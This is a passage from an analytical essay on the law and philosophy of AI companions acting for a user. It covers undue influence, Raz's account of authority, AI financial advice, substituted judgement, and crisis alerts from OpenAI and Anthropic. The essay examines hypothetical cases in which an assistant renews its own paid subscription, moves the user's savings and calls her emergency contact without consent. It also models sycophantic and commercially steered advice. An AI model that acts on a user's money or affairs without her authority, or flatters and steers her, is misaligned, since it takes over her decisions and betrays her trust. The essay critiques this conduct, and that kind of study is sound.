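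Most courts still say that friendship alone does not create fiduciary duties. Johnson's *Old College Friends Do Not Generally Owe Fiduciary Duties To Each Other* describes a 2020 Texas case about two men who met at college in the 1960s, lost touch for over thirty years, and went into business together after meeting again at a wedding. Leib has in mind friends who are closer than this in daily life, and he accepts that judges would have to examine each friendship.

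He wants courts to accept a close friendship as grounds for fiduciary duties without separate proof that one friend dominated the other. The duties would be mild, and courts would step in only for serious disloyalty. They would often award a betrayed friend a share of the profit that reflects his contribution, instead of all of it. John might therefore recover something for his part in developing the idea, but not the whole million.

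Leib considers several objections to treating friends as fiduciaries. Friends are supposed to be equals, while fiduciaries usually have more power than the people they serve. He replies that equals can still hurt each other, as business partners do. Friends' obligations are mutual, while fiduciary duties usually run in one direction, but he sees no reason why two people can't owe each other loyalty. Friends are also free to leave, but Leib points out that agents are too, and that leaving a real friendship is seldom painless.

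A more serious worry, which Leib takes from Larry Ribstein, is that legal duties may crowd out trust. People who have to think about future lawsuits may start to treat each other as opponents. Leib answers that patients still need to trust a surgeon whom they could sue, and that the heavy obligations of marriage don't seem to put many people off marrying. He admits that nobody has tested whether friendships are weaker in states whose courts enforce them.

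In *Huck and Jim and Law*, a review of Leib's later book on the subject, Posner objects that friends' obligations are too fluid for a judge to identify. He also thinks reciprocity already enforces most of them, because someone who never returns a favour soon loses their friends. Friends can write a contract when serious money is involved.

Posner seems right about lifts to the airport and forgotten birthdays, but he is less convincing about David, who might well give up a friendship for a million dollars. Reciprocity would also do little to constrain a chatbot, since it doesn't need Dana's help with anything and she can only take her business elsewhere. Even if Leib is right on every point, and a close friend would owe Dana honesty, a fair price and respect for her secrets, the friend would still have no authority to sign her name.

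### When trust puts consent in doubt

Leib also wants courts to presume goodwill when someone gives or leaves property to a friend. Judges have sometimes presumed the opposite. In *Bernard v. Foley* (2006), a 97-year-old woman had changed her trust three days before she died, in favour of two friends who were caring for her. California's supreme court held that their friendship didn't exempt them from the rule for carers, so they had to prove they hadn't influenced her improperly. The state has since changed the rule to protect some long-standing friends who provide care without pay.

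Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust or dependence. Sometimes there is direct proof of pressure, such as threats or constant nagging, but more often any pressure happened in private between two people who were close. English courts therefore presume undue influence in certain circumstances and leave the person who benefited to disprove it.

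The classic case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave about £7,000 to Miss Skinner, its superior. Under the sisterhood's rules, members had to regard the superior's voice as the voice of God and needed her permission to seek advice from outsiders. Allcard left in 1879 and later sued to recover what remained of the money.

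The Court of Appeal found no sign that Skinner had bullied Allcard or kept anything for herself, since most of the money had gone to charity. The judges still held that Allcard could have recovered what was left if she had acted promptly, because Skinner had great influence over her, the gifts were very large, and she had not been free to get independent advice. Lord Justice Cotton explained that the presumption of undue influence doesn't depend on any wrongful act, and that courts apply it to stop people from abusing the influence such a relationship gives them. Allcard lost because she had waited about six years after leaving before suing, which two of the three judges took as acceptance of the gifts.

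The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the rules on undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). It heard eight cases together, most of them about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. To raise the presumption of undue influence, a person must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, particularly over her finances, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. Courts assume the influence without proof in some relationships, including doctor and patient and solicitor and client, but not in marriage.

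A transaction calls for an explanation if the relationship doesn't readily account for it. Gratitude explains why a patient might give her doctor a bottle of wine at Christmas, but it doesn't seem enough to explain why she would give him her house. The more a transaction harms the person who agreed to it, the better the explanation has to be. Without this second requirement, every gift between people who trust each other would be suspect.

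The person who benefited can rebut the presumption by showing that the other person acted freely, usually because she first had independent advice. An independent adviser has nothing to gain and can tell her what the trusted person may have left out. She can also say no to the adviser instead of to someone she loves. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords required banks to insist that a solicitor meet the wife without her husband present, explain the risks in plain language and confirm in writing that he had done so.

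Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, pointed out that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence, so advice isn't always enough. A wife may know that she could lose the house and sign anyway because she can't face another row. The court therefore considers whether the advice freed her to decide, and a solicitor's certificate isn't conclusive.

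### Dana's renewed subscription

In case (b), Dana's assistant renewed its own premium subscription without asking her. Undue influence has little bearing here because it concerns people who agreed to something, and Dana didn't agree to this renewal. If she accepted automatic renewal when she signed up, the provider could charge her under that contract. But if the assistant used her card without that agreement, the provider has taken her money without permission, and she should get it back.

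It makes no difference that Dana would probably have said yes. English courts are especially strict about this when a fiduciary profits. In *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), a man hid a commission from the two sisters who bought a hotel with him. The court made him hand over his entire profit, although the sisters would still have gone into the deal, on better terms, if they had known. A human agent who spent Dana's money on his own services would face the same difficulty, even if he could show that she liked them.

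Now suppose the assistant had asked. It is one in the morning, and Dana has been talking about her father's death. The assistant tells her how much their talks mean, says her plan is about to end, and asks whether to renew it. She says yes.

If the plan costs $20 a month, her agreement would almost certainly stand. She trusts the assistant a great deal, but she uses the service every night and the price is modest, so the purchase needs no special explanation. The timing was in poor taste, but a court wouldn't presume undue influence because of it.

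It would be different if Dana had agreed to a $3,000 lifetime plan while she still owed $2,000 on the debt in case (c). Few people in her position would make that purchase during a conversation about their father. She had confided in the assistant for eight months and let it use her payment card, and nobody else had advised her. These facts resemble those that raised the presumption against Skinner, although the sum is much smaller and Dana has taken no vow of obedience.

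It seems reasonable to treat the assistant's influence over Dana as the provider's own, much as an employer answers for what its salesman says. The provider chooses how the assistant talks and when it may sell things, and it receives the payment. The provider might argue that Dana trusted the assistant and not the company, whose name she may barely know. In the *Etridge* cases, the husbands had the influence while the banks got the benefit, and a bank could normally keep its security if it had no reason to suspect anything. Unlike the provider, though, those banks did not decide how the husbands used their influence.

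### Consent that the seller helped to produce

A seller can usually answer a complaint by showing that the customer agreed. But Dana's agreement may be partly a result of the provider's own design. The provider made the assistant warm, the warmth helped win her trust, and the trust made her more likely to agree. The experiments on warm replies and manipulative goodbyes didn't test large purchases, though, so they don't show that a friendly chatbot can persuade people to make them.

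*Huguenin v Baseley* (1807) raised a similar problem between two people. A widow had settled property on a clergyman who was managing her affairs. Lord Eldon said the court had to ask "how the intention was produced", not just whether she knew what she was doing. An AI provider can't show how a user's intention was produced by showing only that the user had it.

Taken too far, though, this reasoning would rule out ordinary ways of getting customers to like a business, such as a hairdresser remembering their children or a cereal company putting cartoon animals on the box. Laby cites a 1983 California case about General Foods, in which the court held that a company doesn't become a fiduciary merely by trying to profit from consumers' trust. The *Hopcraft* judges said much the same about car dealers.

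But a hairdresser who remembers a customer's children doesn't usually ask her for $3,000 while she is crying. The English test allows for this difference, because ordinary purchases need no explanation even where trust is deep. For large purchases, the test suggests that the provider needs evidence of Dana's wishes that doesn't come only from the trust it has cultivated, and that this evidence should be stronger when more is at stake.

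The assistant can't supply this by asking "Are you sure?", because Dana would still be answering the assistant she trusts. The *Etridge* solicitor met the wife without her husband, and a company could do something similar by moving the purchase out of the conversation to an ordinary billing page that shows the total cost and the cheaper plans. It could also give Dana a week to change her mind and, for a large sum, encourage her to talk to someone else before buying. Another chatbot might be enough if its maker had no stake in the sale, but a second persona from the same company would not be independent.

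Telling Dana that the provider profits may not work. Miller and Harding describe research by the psychologist Tess Wilkinson-Ryan on why disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. A client who has just learned of the conflict may be less willing to question the advice, because doing so now sounds like an accusation. The adviser may feel freer to pursue his own interests after disclosing them. Software has no conscience, so it would not react this way, but Dana could well feel that refusing would insult a companion that had been so honest with her.

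### Whether this treats attached adults as incompetent

Dana might find all of this insulting. She is a competent adult, and others spend far more than $3,000 on hobbies or unsuitable partners without having to justify it to a judge. If her affection for the assistant makes her choices suspect, the law seems to treat attachment as a kind of mental weakness.

A person can be unduly influenced without lacking the capacity to decide. Courts have a separate doctrine for incapacity, and nobody suggested that it applied to Allcard. Lord Justice Lindley wrote in her case that the aim was to protect people from being victimised by others, not to save them from their own folly. Dana can therefore make a bad bargain with a stranger and be bound by it. Even a contract made under undue influence remains valid unless she asks the court to set it aside, so she can keep her lifetime plan if she is happy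 with it.

In their chapter, as Miller and Harding summarise it, Carolyn McLeod and Emma Ryman also argue that people can trust someone with power over their affairs without giving up their autonomy. Whether they keep it depends on how both parties behave. A client who hands over every decision, or follows advice blindly, loses control of her life, but she can instead keep some decisions for herself and take an active part in the rest. A good fiduciary helps her do this by refusing to take on too much, discouraging blind reliance and giving her the information she needs.

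The same can be true of an assistant. Suppose it had told Dana, "That's a lot of money while you still have the debt. The monthly plan would give you the same conversations, so look at both tomorrow." She would probably listen because she trusts it, and she would be better able to choose. McLeod and Ryman's account therefore gives her reason to doubt particular agreements that someone obtained by encouraging her to stop thinking, but not to trust less in general.

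Lindley's test was whether a gift was too large to explain by "the ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". Most judges can imagine spending a lot on a husband, but some may find it inexplicable that anyone would pay $3,000 to keep talking to a machine, and could mistake an unusual preference for a manipulated one. A court should judge the purchase by what the assistant does for Dana, how much she can afford and how the provider sold it to her, not by whether the judge would want such a companion.

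Independent advice protects her here as well. If she talks the plan over with her sister, sleeps on it and still buys it, she has good evidence that the decision is her own, even if her sister thinks it's odd.

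## Whether better judgement gives a chatbot authority

If Dana's assistant handles money better than she does, leaving the decisions to her may make her poorer. One well-known theory of authority suggests that she should then do what the assistant tells her, even if there is no contract, licence or close relationship.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority earns its right to rule by serving the people under it. According to his "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the other person would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by deciding for herself what to do. Those reasons include her interests and her duties to others.

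Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, illustrate this with a speed limit. A driver who works out the fastest safe speed on every stretch of road will sometimes get it wrong, so in the long run she does better by keeping to the sign. The limit then replaces her own estimate rather than being weighed alongside it. Raz calls such a reason pre-emptive.

In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) sets out two further conditions. The first is that the directive must rest on reasons that already apply to the person. If an assistant told Dana to renew her subscription because its provider needed the revenue, the directive would fail this condition, since the provider's need isn't one of her reasons. The second, the independence condition, is that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Raz thought that people partly create their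 own lives by choosing their projects and relationships, so they have reason to make some decisions themselves even if someone else would make them better. Dana might do well to let an expert pick her pension fund, but even a matchmaker with an excellent record wouldn't have the authority to order her to marry someone.

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they can't reliably follow it. Kirby asks whether they must also believe it is legitimate, and finds support for both answers in Raz's writings. If belief isn't necessary, a chatbot could have authority over Dana without her ever having accepted it. If belief is necessary, she still relies on her own judgement, because she has concluded that the chatbot's instructions are worth following. The second reading seems better, but it means that Dana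 needs good evidence that the chatbot's judgement is better than hers, and her fondness for it isn't such evidence.

Raz thinks consent can seldom justify an authority that doesn't already serve people well. Agency law is almost the opposite, because a principal can appoint an agent with poor judgement. On Raz's view, Dana's eight months of trust would therefore do little to justify the assistant's authority, except where she had checked its advice and found it good.

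### Darwall's objection and Raz's reply

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that being right about what someone should do does not give anyone the standing to demand it. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to notice that you are in pain, which gives him a reason to move, or you could demand that he move, in which case he is answerable to you if he doesn't. You claim authority only when you make the demand, and Darwall holds that one person has authority over another only if the other is answerable for complying.

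*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) explains Darwall's main counterexample to Raz's thesis. Suppose Darwall would save for retirement more sensibly if he treated a financial expert's instructions as orders. Raz's thesis seems to imply that she has authority over him. But if he ignores her and buys a boat, he has only been imprudent and hasn't disobeyed anyone. Similarly, someone might get up more reliably by treating the recorded voice on her alarm clock as a commanding officer, but the clock has no right to her obedience. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall calls the benefits of obeying "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority.

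Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the financial expert has no authority over what Darwall does, but denied that his thesis implied otherwise. She has epistemic authority, which means Darwall should believe her about which fund is best because she is the expert. Once he believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so he gains nothing by also treating her word as an order. A traffic rule is different because there is no right side of the road for an expert to tell drivers about until a legislature picks one.

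Most of what a chatbot tells its user resembles the expert's advice, not the traffic rule. If Raz's reply is correct, even a theory that bases authority on good judgement implies that Dana has reason to believe the chatbot but no duty to obey it.

Star and Delmas agree with Raz on the thesis but are more willing to call an adviser's orders binding. They think that if a man hires a life coach to improve his discipline, the coach's order to get up at seven binds him, though nobody should blame him morally for staying in bed. They contrast the coach with a stranger who has secretly gathered accurate information about someone and arrives with an instruction that could change her life. Darwall could say that only the coach has authority because only the coach has an agreement with the client. Star and Delmas answer that the client has good grounds to trust the coach, and nobody has such grounds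 to trust the stranger.

One way to decide between these explanations is to suppose that the stranger proves his expertise beyond doubt. Most people would probably listen to him carefully and still feel free to ignore him, which suggests that the agreement matters. Dana's assistant falls somewhere between the two. She gave it the information herself, but she started using it for company and never asked it to manage her finances.

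### Believing an AI

Dana might still owe the assistant's opinions a good deal of respect. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that people should replace their own reasons for a belief with the output of any AI that is reliably better than they are. The argument for this view is that if a system has a record of being right more often than its user, she seems likely to make more mistakes if she also gives weight to her own opinion.

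A made-up example shows why this is tempting. Suppose Dana is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions, her adviser is right about 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 45% of questions, and the adviser will be right in two-thirds of those disagreements. Dana will be right 75% of the time if she always sides with the adviser, but only 67.5% of the time if she backs herself in a random half of the disagreements.

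Dana doesn't have to pick at random, though. Lange thinks she should treat the system's output as a strong reason to add to her own, and lists four situations in which she should withhold or reconsider her deference:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- She knows something that the system probably hasn't taken into account.

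Otherwise she should defer. In practice this is fairly close to the view Lange rejects, since deference is still the default. But she has to keep thinking about the question to notice an exception, and Lange worries that AI makes people stop doing so. A system with an impressive record gives fewer signs of trouble than a human expert, who may hesitate or contradict himself, and users may assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know.

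Lange thought in 2025 that few systems deserved this kind of deference. Narrow tools for reading medical scans came closest, because hospitals test them on a defined task and doctors can question odd results. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Lange's standard also requires continuing reliability checks and a way for users to detect failures, and greater capability doesn't automatically provide either. A companion chatbot that discusses subjects as different as grief, pensions and dinner is also hard to test as a whole.

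### When the advice isn't candid

The track-record argument also depends on users getting the system's best judgement. They may not if the system tends to flatter them or if its provider profits from certain answers. The following example and its figures are invented.

Suppose again that a user decides well 60% of the time and that candid advice is right 75% of the time. On a share *s* of questions, the system merely repeats the user's own view, so it is right 60% of the time. On another share *c*, commercial interest steers the answer, which is then right only 40% of the time. If she follows all of its advice, her accuracy is:

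0.75(1 − *s* − *c*) + 0.60*s* + 0.40*c*

| Share repeating her view (*s*) | Share steered by commercial interest (*c*) | Her accuracy if she always follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 67.5% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 64.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 57% |

In the last row she would do better to decide everything alone, although the system can be right far more often than she is, because only a fifth of its answers are candid. The formula simplifies to 0.75 − 0.15*s* − 0.35*c*, so a steered answer lowers accuracy more than twice as much as a flattering one. With *s* at 0.5, following the advice is worse than deciding alone when *c* is above about 0.21.

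In this model, flattery alone can't push her below 60%, because it only repeats her own opinion. In practice, it could still do harm by making her more confident in her mistakes, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest. Their results don't give a value for *s*, however, because a system can also agree with someone who is right.

If the user could recognise the steered answers and decide those questions herself, she would be right 63% of the time in the worst case, slightly more often than if she decided every question herself. Raz's requirement that people can know who has authority is therefore important, because a user who can't tell which fifth of the answers is candid has no good reason to treat any particular answer as binding, however capable the system is.

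### How good AI financial advice is

AI advice seems to be good in at least one area, personal finance. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI and request advice on spending and investing. Nearly half had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

The researchers then simulated people who followed all of GPT-5.2's advice from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they took a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures, and sent it to the model. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation added random changes in pay, employment and share prices, and the next year began from the result.

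Following the advice would have brought most respondents closer to what economists recommend. Almost everyone over 30 in the simulation had a sizeable savings buffer, and more than 99% owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. After 45, they gradually reduced the proportion they held in shares. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. The advice also did much more than repeat respondents' own ideas. For example, 83% of replies discussed keeping money within easy reach, usually as an emergency fund, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it.

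The model gave weaker advice when circumstances changed. It advised people who lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings to live on, and it let their investments drift instead of rebalancing them. Detailed requests written by the researchers produced better advice on spending but didn't fix the drift. Requests written by women led to about 4 to 5% less wealth around retirement than requests written by men. About two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended shareholdings arose because men and women asked different questions, and the rest because the model answered the same question differently when the writer claimed to be a woman.

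This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can give sound financial advice to people who ask ordinary questions. But the study compared the advice with an economic theory, not with how people fared after taking it. Each request also started a new conversation, so the results don't show what happens when someone asks a companion chatbot she has talked to for months, whose maker may have something to sell.

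In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey reports Choukhmane's suggestion that people start by using AI to understand money better, rather than simply following what it says. This fits Raz's reply to Darwall, since a client who understands the advice no longer needs to take it as an order.

### Dana's debt payment

In case (c), the assistant moved $2,000 from Dana's savings to pay a debt. Suppose the debt costs her 24% a year and her savings earn 4%. Keeping both costs her about $400 a year, so paying the debt looks sensible. Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation can't confirm this, because nobody in it could borrow. But the sample reply they print, to a young worker on $29,480, recommends paying off high-interest debt before investing. It also recommends building an emergency fund, starting with $1,000. If the $2,000 was all Dana had, the same advice might have meant keeping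 half of it.

She had also been saving the money for a trip. The assistant can calculate the interest far more reliably than she can, but under Raz's independence condition, questions like whether the trip is worth $400 to her are hers to decide. The assistant could have given her the figures and let her choose.

Dana may have known the figures already and kept putting the payment off. This would be a harder case for Raz's reply, because Dana would lack resolve rather than information. She might do better if she treated "pay it tonight" as an order, like the man who hired a coach to get him out of bed. Star and Delmas might then say that the assistant's instruction binds her, provided she has good grounds to trust it.

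Even if better judgement gives the assistant authority, that authority only gives Dana a reason to make the payment. Raz's theory concerns authority over people, and the assistant needed authority to act for her. Star and Delmas cite Raz's example of someone who knocks out people with dangerous diseases and locks them up to protect the public. Raz thought this could be justified but wouldn't be an exercise of authority over them. Moving Dana's money is more like this than like giving her an order, because it left her with nothing to obey or refuse.

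Being right about how someone should use their money therefore doesn't give an assistant the right to move it. If the payment saved Dana interest, she may have little financial loss, but the assistant still made a decision that was hers to make. She could have dealt with her procrastination by telling the assistant, "If I haven't paid this by Friday, pay it, but leave me at least $1,000," which would have given it permission to do almost the same thing.

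### Predicting what a patient would choose

The case for choosing whoever judges best is much stronger when the person affected can't answer for herself. Somebody else has to decide on an unconscious patient's treatment, but Dana could have answered a question about her savings.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops. Doctors revive her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no advance directive, a document recording which treatments a person would want, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

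In many places, the person who decides for such a patient, called a surrogate, must try to do what she would have wanted, as guardians often must. Lawyers and doctors call this substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong about what the patient would have wanted in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues report that when the best treatment is medically unclear, surrogates do only slightly better than chance. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

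The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from a survey of the treatments wanted by people who resemble her in age, sex and other respects. Critics replied that what most women of S's age would want is not S's own reason for choosing a treatment. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. They would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questions about her values, ideally with her advance permission. The P4 might predict that S would want to keep the feeding tube even if most similar women would not.

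Nobody had built a P4 when it was proposed. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that other researchers have since tested a similar prototype using somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy was 70.6%, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of those developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4 as too optimistic. If that figure were comparable with the review's, the prototype would predict correctly for about four more patients in a hundred. But the two figures come from different studies, so the difference may not be real. The prototype is also still wrong for nearly three patients in ten.

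No test can fully settle how accurate such predictions are. Researchers usually ask healthy people what they would want in an imagined illness and check whether the prediction matches. But someone who is ill may want something else. Patients who recover can say what they would have wanted, but the illness may have changed their minds.

### Whether the best predictor should decide

Suppose that a future P4 predicts patients' choices clearly better than their families do. If the aim is to give S the treatment she would have chosen, letting her husband overrule the program will more often give her the wrong one. That is a serious drawback, and it seems callous to accept it just because he is human.

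*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgement that are conflated in this argument: the factual question of what the patient would have chosen, and the moral claim that her choice should settle what happens. A better predictor helps answer only the factual question. Some people dispute the moral claim, for example because they think the family's welfare should count too.

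Even someone who accepts both parts may not want the most accurate predictor to decide. Earp and colleagues discuss Mainz's point that patients can have preferences about how others make decisions for them. S might want her husband to choose, knowing he could get it wrong, because she trusts him and he will have to live with the result. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could predict this preference as well. But if S would have objected to a program deciding for her, she would hardly be reassured that a program had predicted her objection.

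Starke and Jox also argued that respecting a patient means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, which comes from knowing her and her history. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what understanding involves, and that patients don't always reason their way to their preferences. Surrogates who guess patients' preferences little better than chance may not understand those patients well either. Still, a husband can know things that no archive contains. If S had visited an uncle in a nursing home the week before her collapse and come home saying "never do that to me", her husband should be able to tell the doctors that the prediction is out of date.

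Among people, too, accuracy doesn't determine who holds the power to decide. If a colleague who had shared an office with S for years could predict S's wishes better than S's husband could, the hospital should want to hear from the colleague, but it wouldn't let her sign the forms. The husband's power comes from the law or from S's own appointment of him, and it carries duties that he can answer for. Legislators could give a predictor's output more weight, perhaps by requiring surrogates to consider it, but its legal force would then come from the statute and not from the 70.6%. Earp and colleagues present the P4 mainly as support for surrogates, and it could be very useful in a case like S's, where the people who love her disagree.

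A more promising idea is to make the prediction while the patient can still correct it. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with suggesting that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) likewise favours digital tools that help people choose over tools that infer what they would have chosen. Dana could try this now. Her assistant could draft a directive from their eight months of conversations, and she could cross out anything that was wrong before signing it.

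## Acting in an emergency without the user's agreement

In case (d), Dana tells her assistant late one night that she is thinking of suicide, and it calls her emergency contact without asking her. Most people would forgive a stranger for doing that. The law has long let people step in for others during an emergency, and the conditions it sets have little to do with how close the two people are.

### Managing another person's affairs

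Suppose a storm breaks a window in a house while the owners are abroad and can't be reached, and Marcus pays a glazier to board it up. In countries whose law descends from Roman law, such as France and Germany, he can usually recover the cost from the owners, even if he has no contract with them and has never met them. The rule is called *negotiorum gestio*, Latin for the management of affairs.

Under the German Civil Code, Marcus must act as the neighbours' interests and their actual or presumed wishes require. He must tell them as soon as he can and wait for their decision unless delay would be dangerous. If he should have known that they didn't want his help, he has to pay for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully. But someone who is averting an urgent danger is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

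Under the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model European code that a group of academics published in 2009, a person has no reasonable ground for stepping in if he had a reasonable opportunity to discover the other person's wishes and didn't take it. Dana's assistant would fail this test for cancelling the visit, renewing its subscription and paying the debt, since it could have asked her first each time.

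Countries' laws differ on how much power an emergency gives the person who steps in. German law lets Marcus recover his expenses, but a contract he signs in the neighbours' names doesn't bind them unless they later approve it. French law makes them honour useful commitments he made in their interest, so need alone can give a stranger some power to bind another person.

Suicide is a hard case for a rule based on presumed wishes, because a man who has jumped into a river to kill himself apparently doesn't want anyone to pull him out. German lawyers have usually treated the rescue as justified anyway, often because they doubt that a suicidal person has chosen freely.

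English and American courts are warier of uninvited help. In an 1886 case about an insurance policy, Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Someone who mows a lawn unasked while the owner is on holiday and then sends a bill is an "officious intermeddler" and cannot collect payment. But a doctor who treats an unconscious patient can usually charge for it, because the patient would presumably have wanted the treatment.

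### Agency of necessity

English law recognises an agency of necessity, which developed mainly from shipping. A captain in a distant port with a damaged ship and a rotting cargo could not wait months for a reply from the cargo's owners. If he sold the cargo, the sale bound them, provided it was necessary and he acted honestly on their behalf.

Judges later applied similar reasoning on land. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived by train with nobody to collect it, so the railway put it in a stable, and the owner had to pay the bill. But in *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway sold tomatoes that were starting to spoil after a strike delayed them. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first and didn't.

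An existing relationship helps determine who may act in an emergency. English courts have mostly kept agency of necessity for people who, like the captain and the railway, already had the owners' goods in their care. A defender of Dana's assistant might point out that she had likewise put her messages and calendar in its care. But the captain's extra power came from the emergency, and he lost it once he could reach the owners. Telephones have made it rare for an owner to be out of reach, and Dana was talking to her assistant when it made the call.

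In *Re F* (1989), the House of Lords extended the idea of necessity to the care of adults who can't consent. Lord Goff said that it must be impracticable to communicate with the person, and that the helper must do what a reasonable person would do in the person's best interests. He ruled out acting against wishes that they are able to form rationally, or when someone more suitable is available and willing. Being close to the person is neither necessary nor enough to meet these conditions.

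### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

In 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

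Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person to whom their patient poses a serious danger. The duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that the danger exists. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. Many other states have since adopted a version of the rule, though some permit a warning without requiring it.

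The relationship matters more here than in the rescue cases. American law doesn't normally require people to protect strangers from each other, so a neighbour who had overheard Poddar would probably have had no duty to protect Tarasoff. The therapist had one because of his special relationship with Poddar, his patient. But that duty to her gave him no power to act in Poddar's name.

Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenspoon*, a couple argued that their daughter's psychiatrist should have warned them that she might kill herself. A California appeal court held that the *Tarasoff* duty to warn does not apply when a patient endangers only herself, though a psychiatrist may still have to take reasonable steps to prevent her death. Federal privacy rules allow health professionals to disclose what is needed to avert a serious and imminent threat. A human therapist could therefore often call Dana's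 contact if her life were in danger, but *Tarasoff* wouldn't require it.

These cases involve three different acts. If the assistant texts Marcus from Dana's number, "Can you come over? I need you", he will think she wrote it, so the assistant is acting for her and needs her authority. If the provider tells Marcus in its own name that Dana may be in danger, it is warning him for her sake and needs a good enough reason to break a confidence. If the provider tells the police that Dana has threatened her sister, it is warning them for her sister's sake, and it is clearly not acting on Dana's behalf, since she may go to prison as a result.

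### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

ChatGPT lets an adult user name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature began rolling out in May. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, and the user can remove or replace the contact at any time.

If automated systems detect a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify her contact, and suggests ways for her to start the conversation herself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious risk, the contact receives a short message without a transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message, which states that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" and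 asks the contact to get in touch. The company stresses that this is not an emergency service.

The company writes this alert about the user in its own name, and she has agreed to it in advance. The alert is also consistent with some older rules about helping people. The contact accepts the role, as an agent would, and the user hears about the alert before anyone sends it.

Parents get broader alerts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the company may tell the parent about a serious risk of self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or that it has closed the teenager's account over violence. The parent can't read the conversations. Either of them can unlink the accounts, but the parent is told if the teenager does. When OpenAI introduced the controls, its *Introducing parental controls* said that the company would rather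 alert a parent to a danger that wasn't real than stay silent, and that it was still working out when to contact emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent.

OpenAI notifies the police mainly to protect other people. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that it does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", after trained staff have reviewed the case. A risk can qualify even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method and a time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that point, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

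OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. One referral, which reached Brazil through the FBI, concerned a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

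Anthropic leaves more to the user when she is the one at risk. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that offers helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan (a short list of things that help and people to call). A separate detection system triggers the banner, which the user can dismiss. Anthropic doesn't send her conversations to the helplines. It has an internal procedure for deciding how to respond if it learns of a risk another way, such as from another person's report.

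Anthropic does report threats against others. In September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring sent the messages to human reviewers, who told the police (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

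### What American and Chinese rules require

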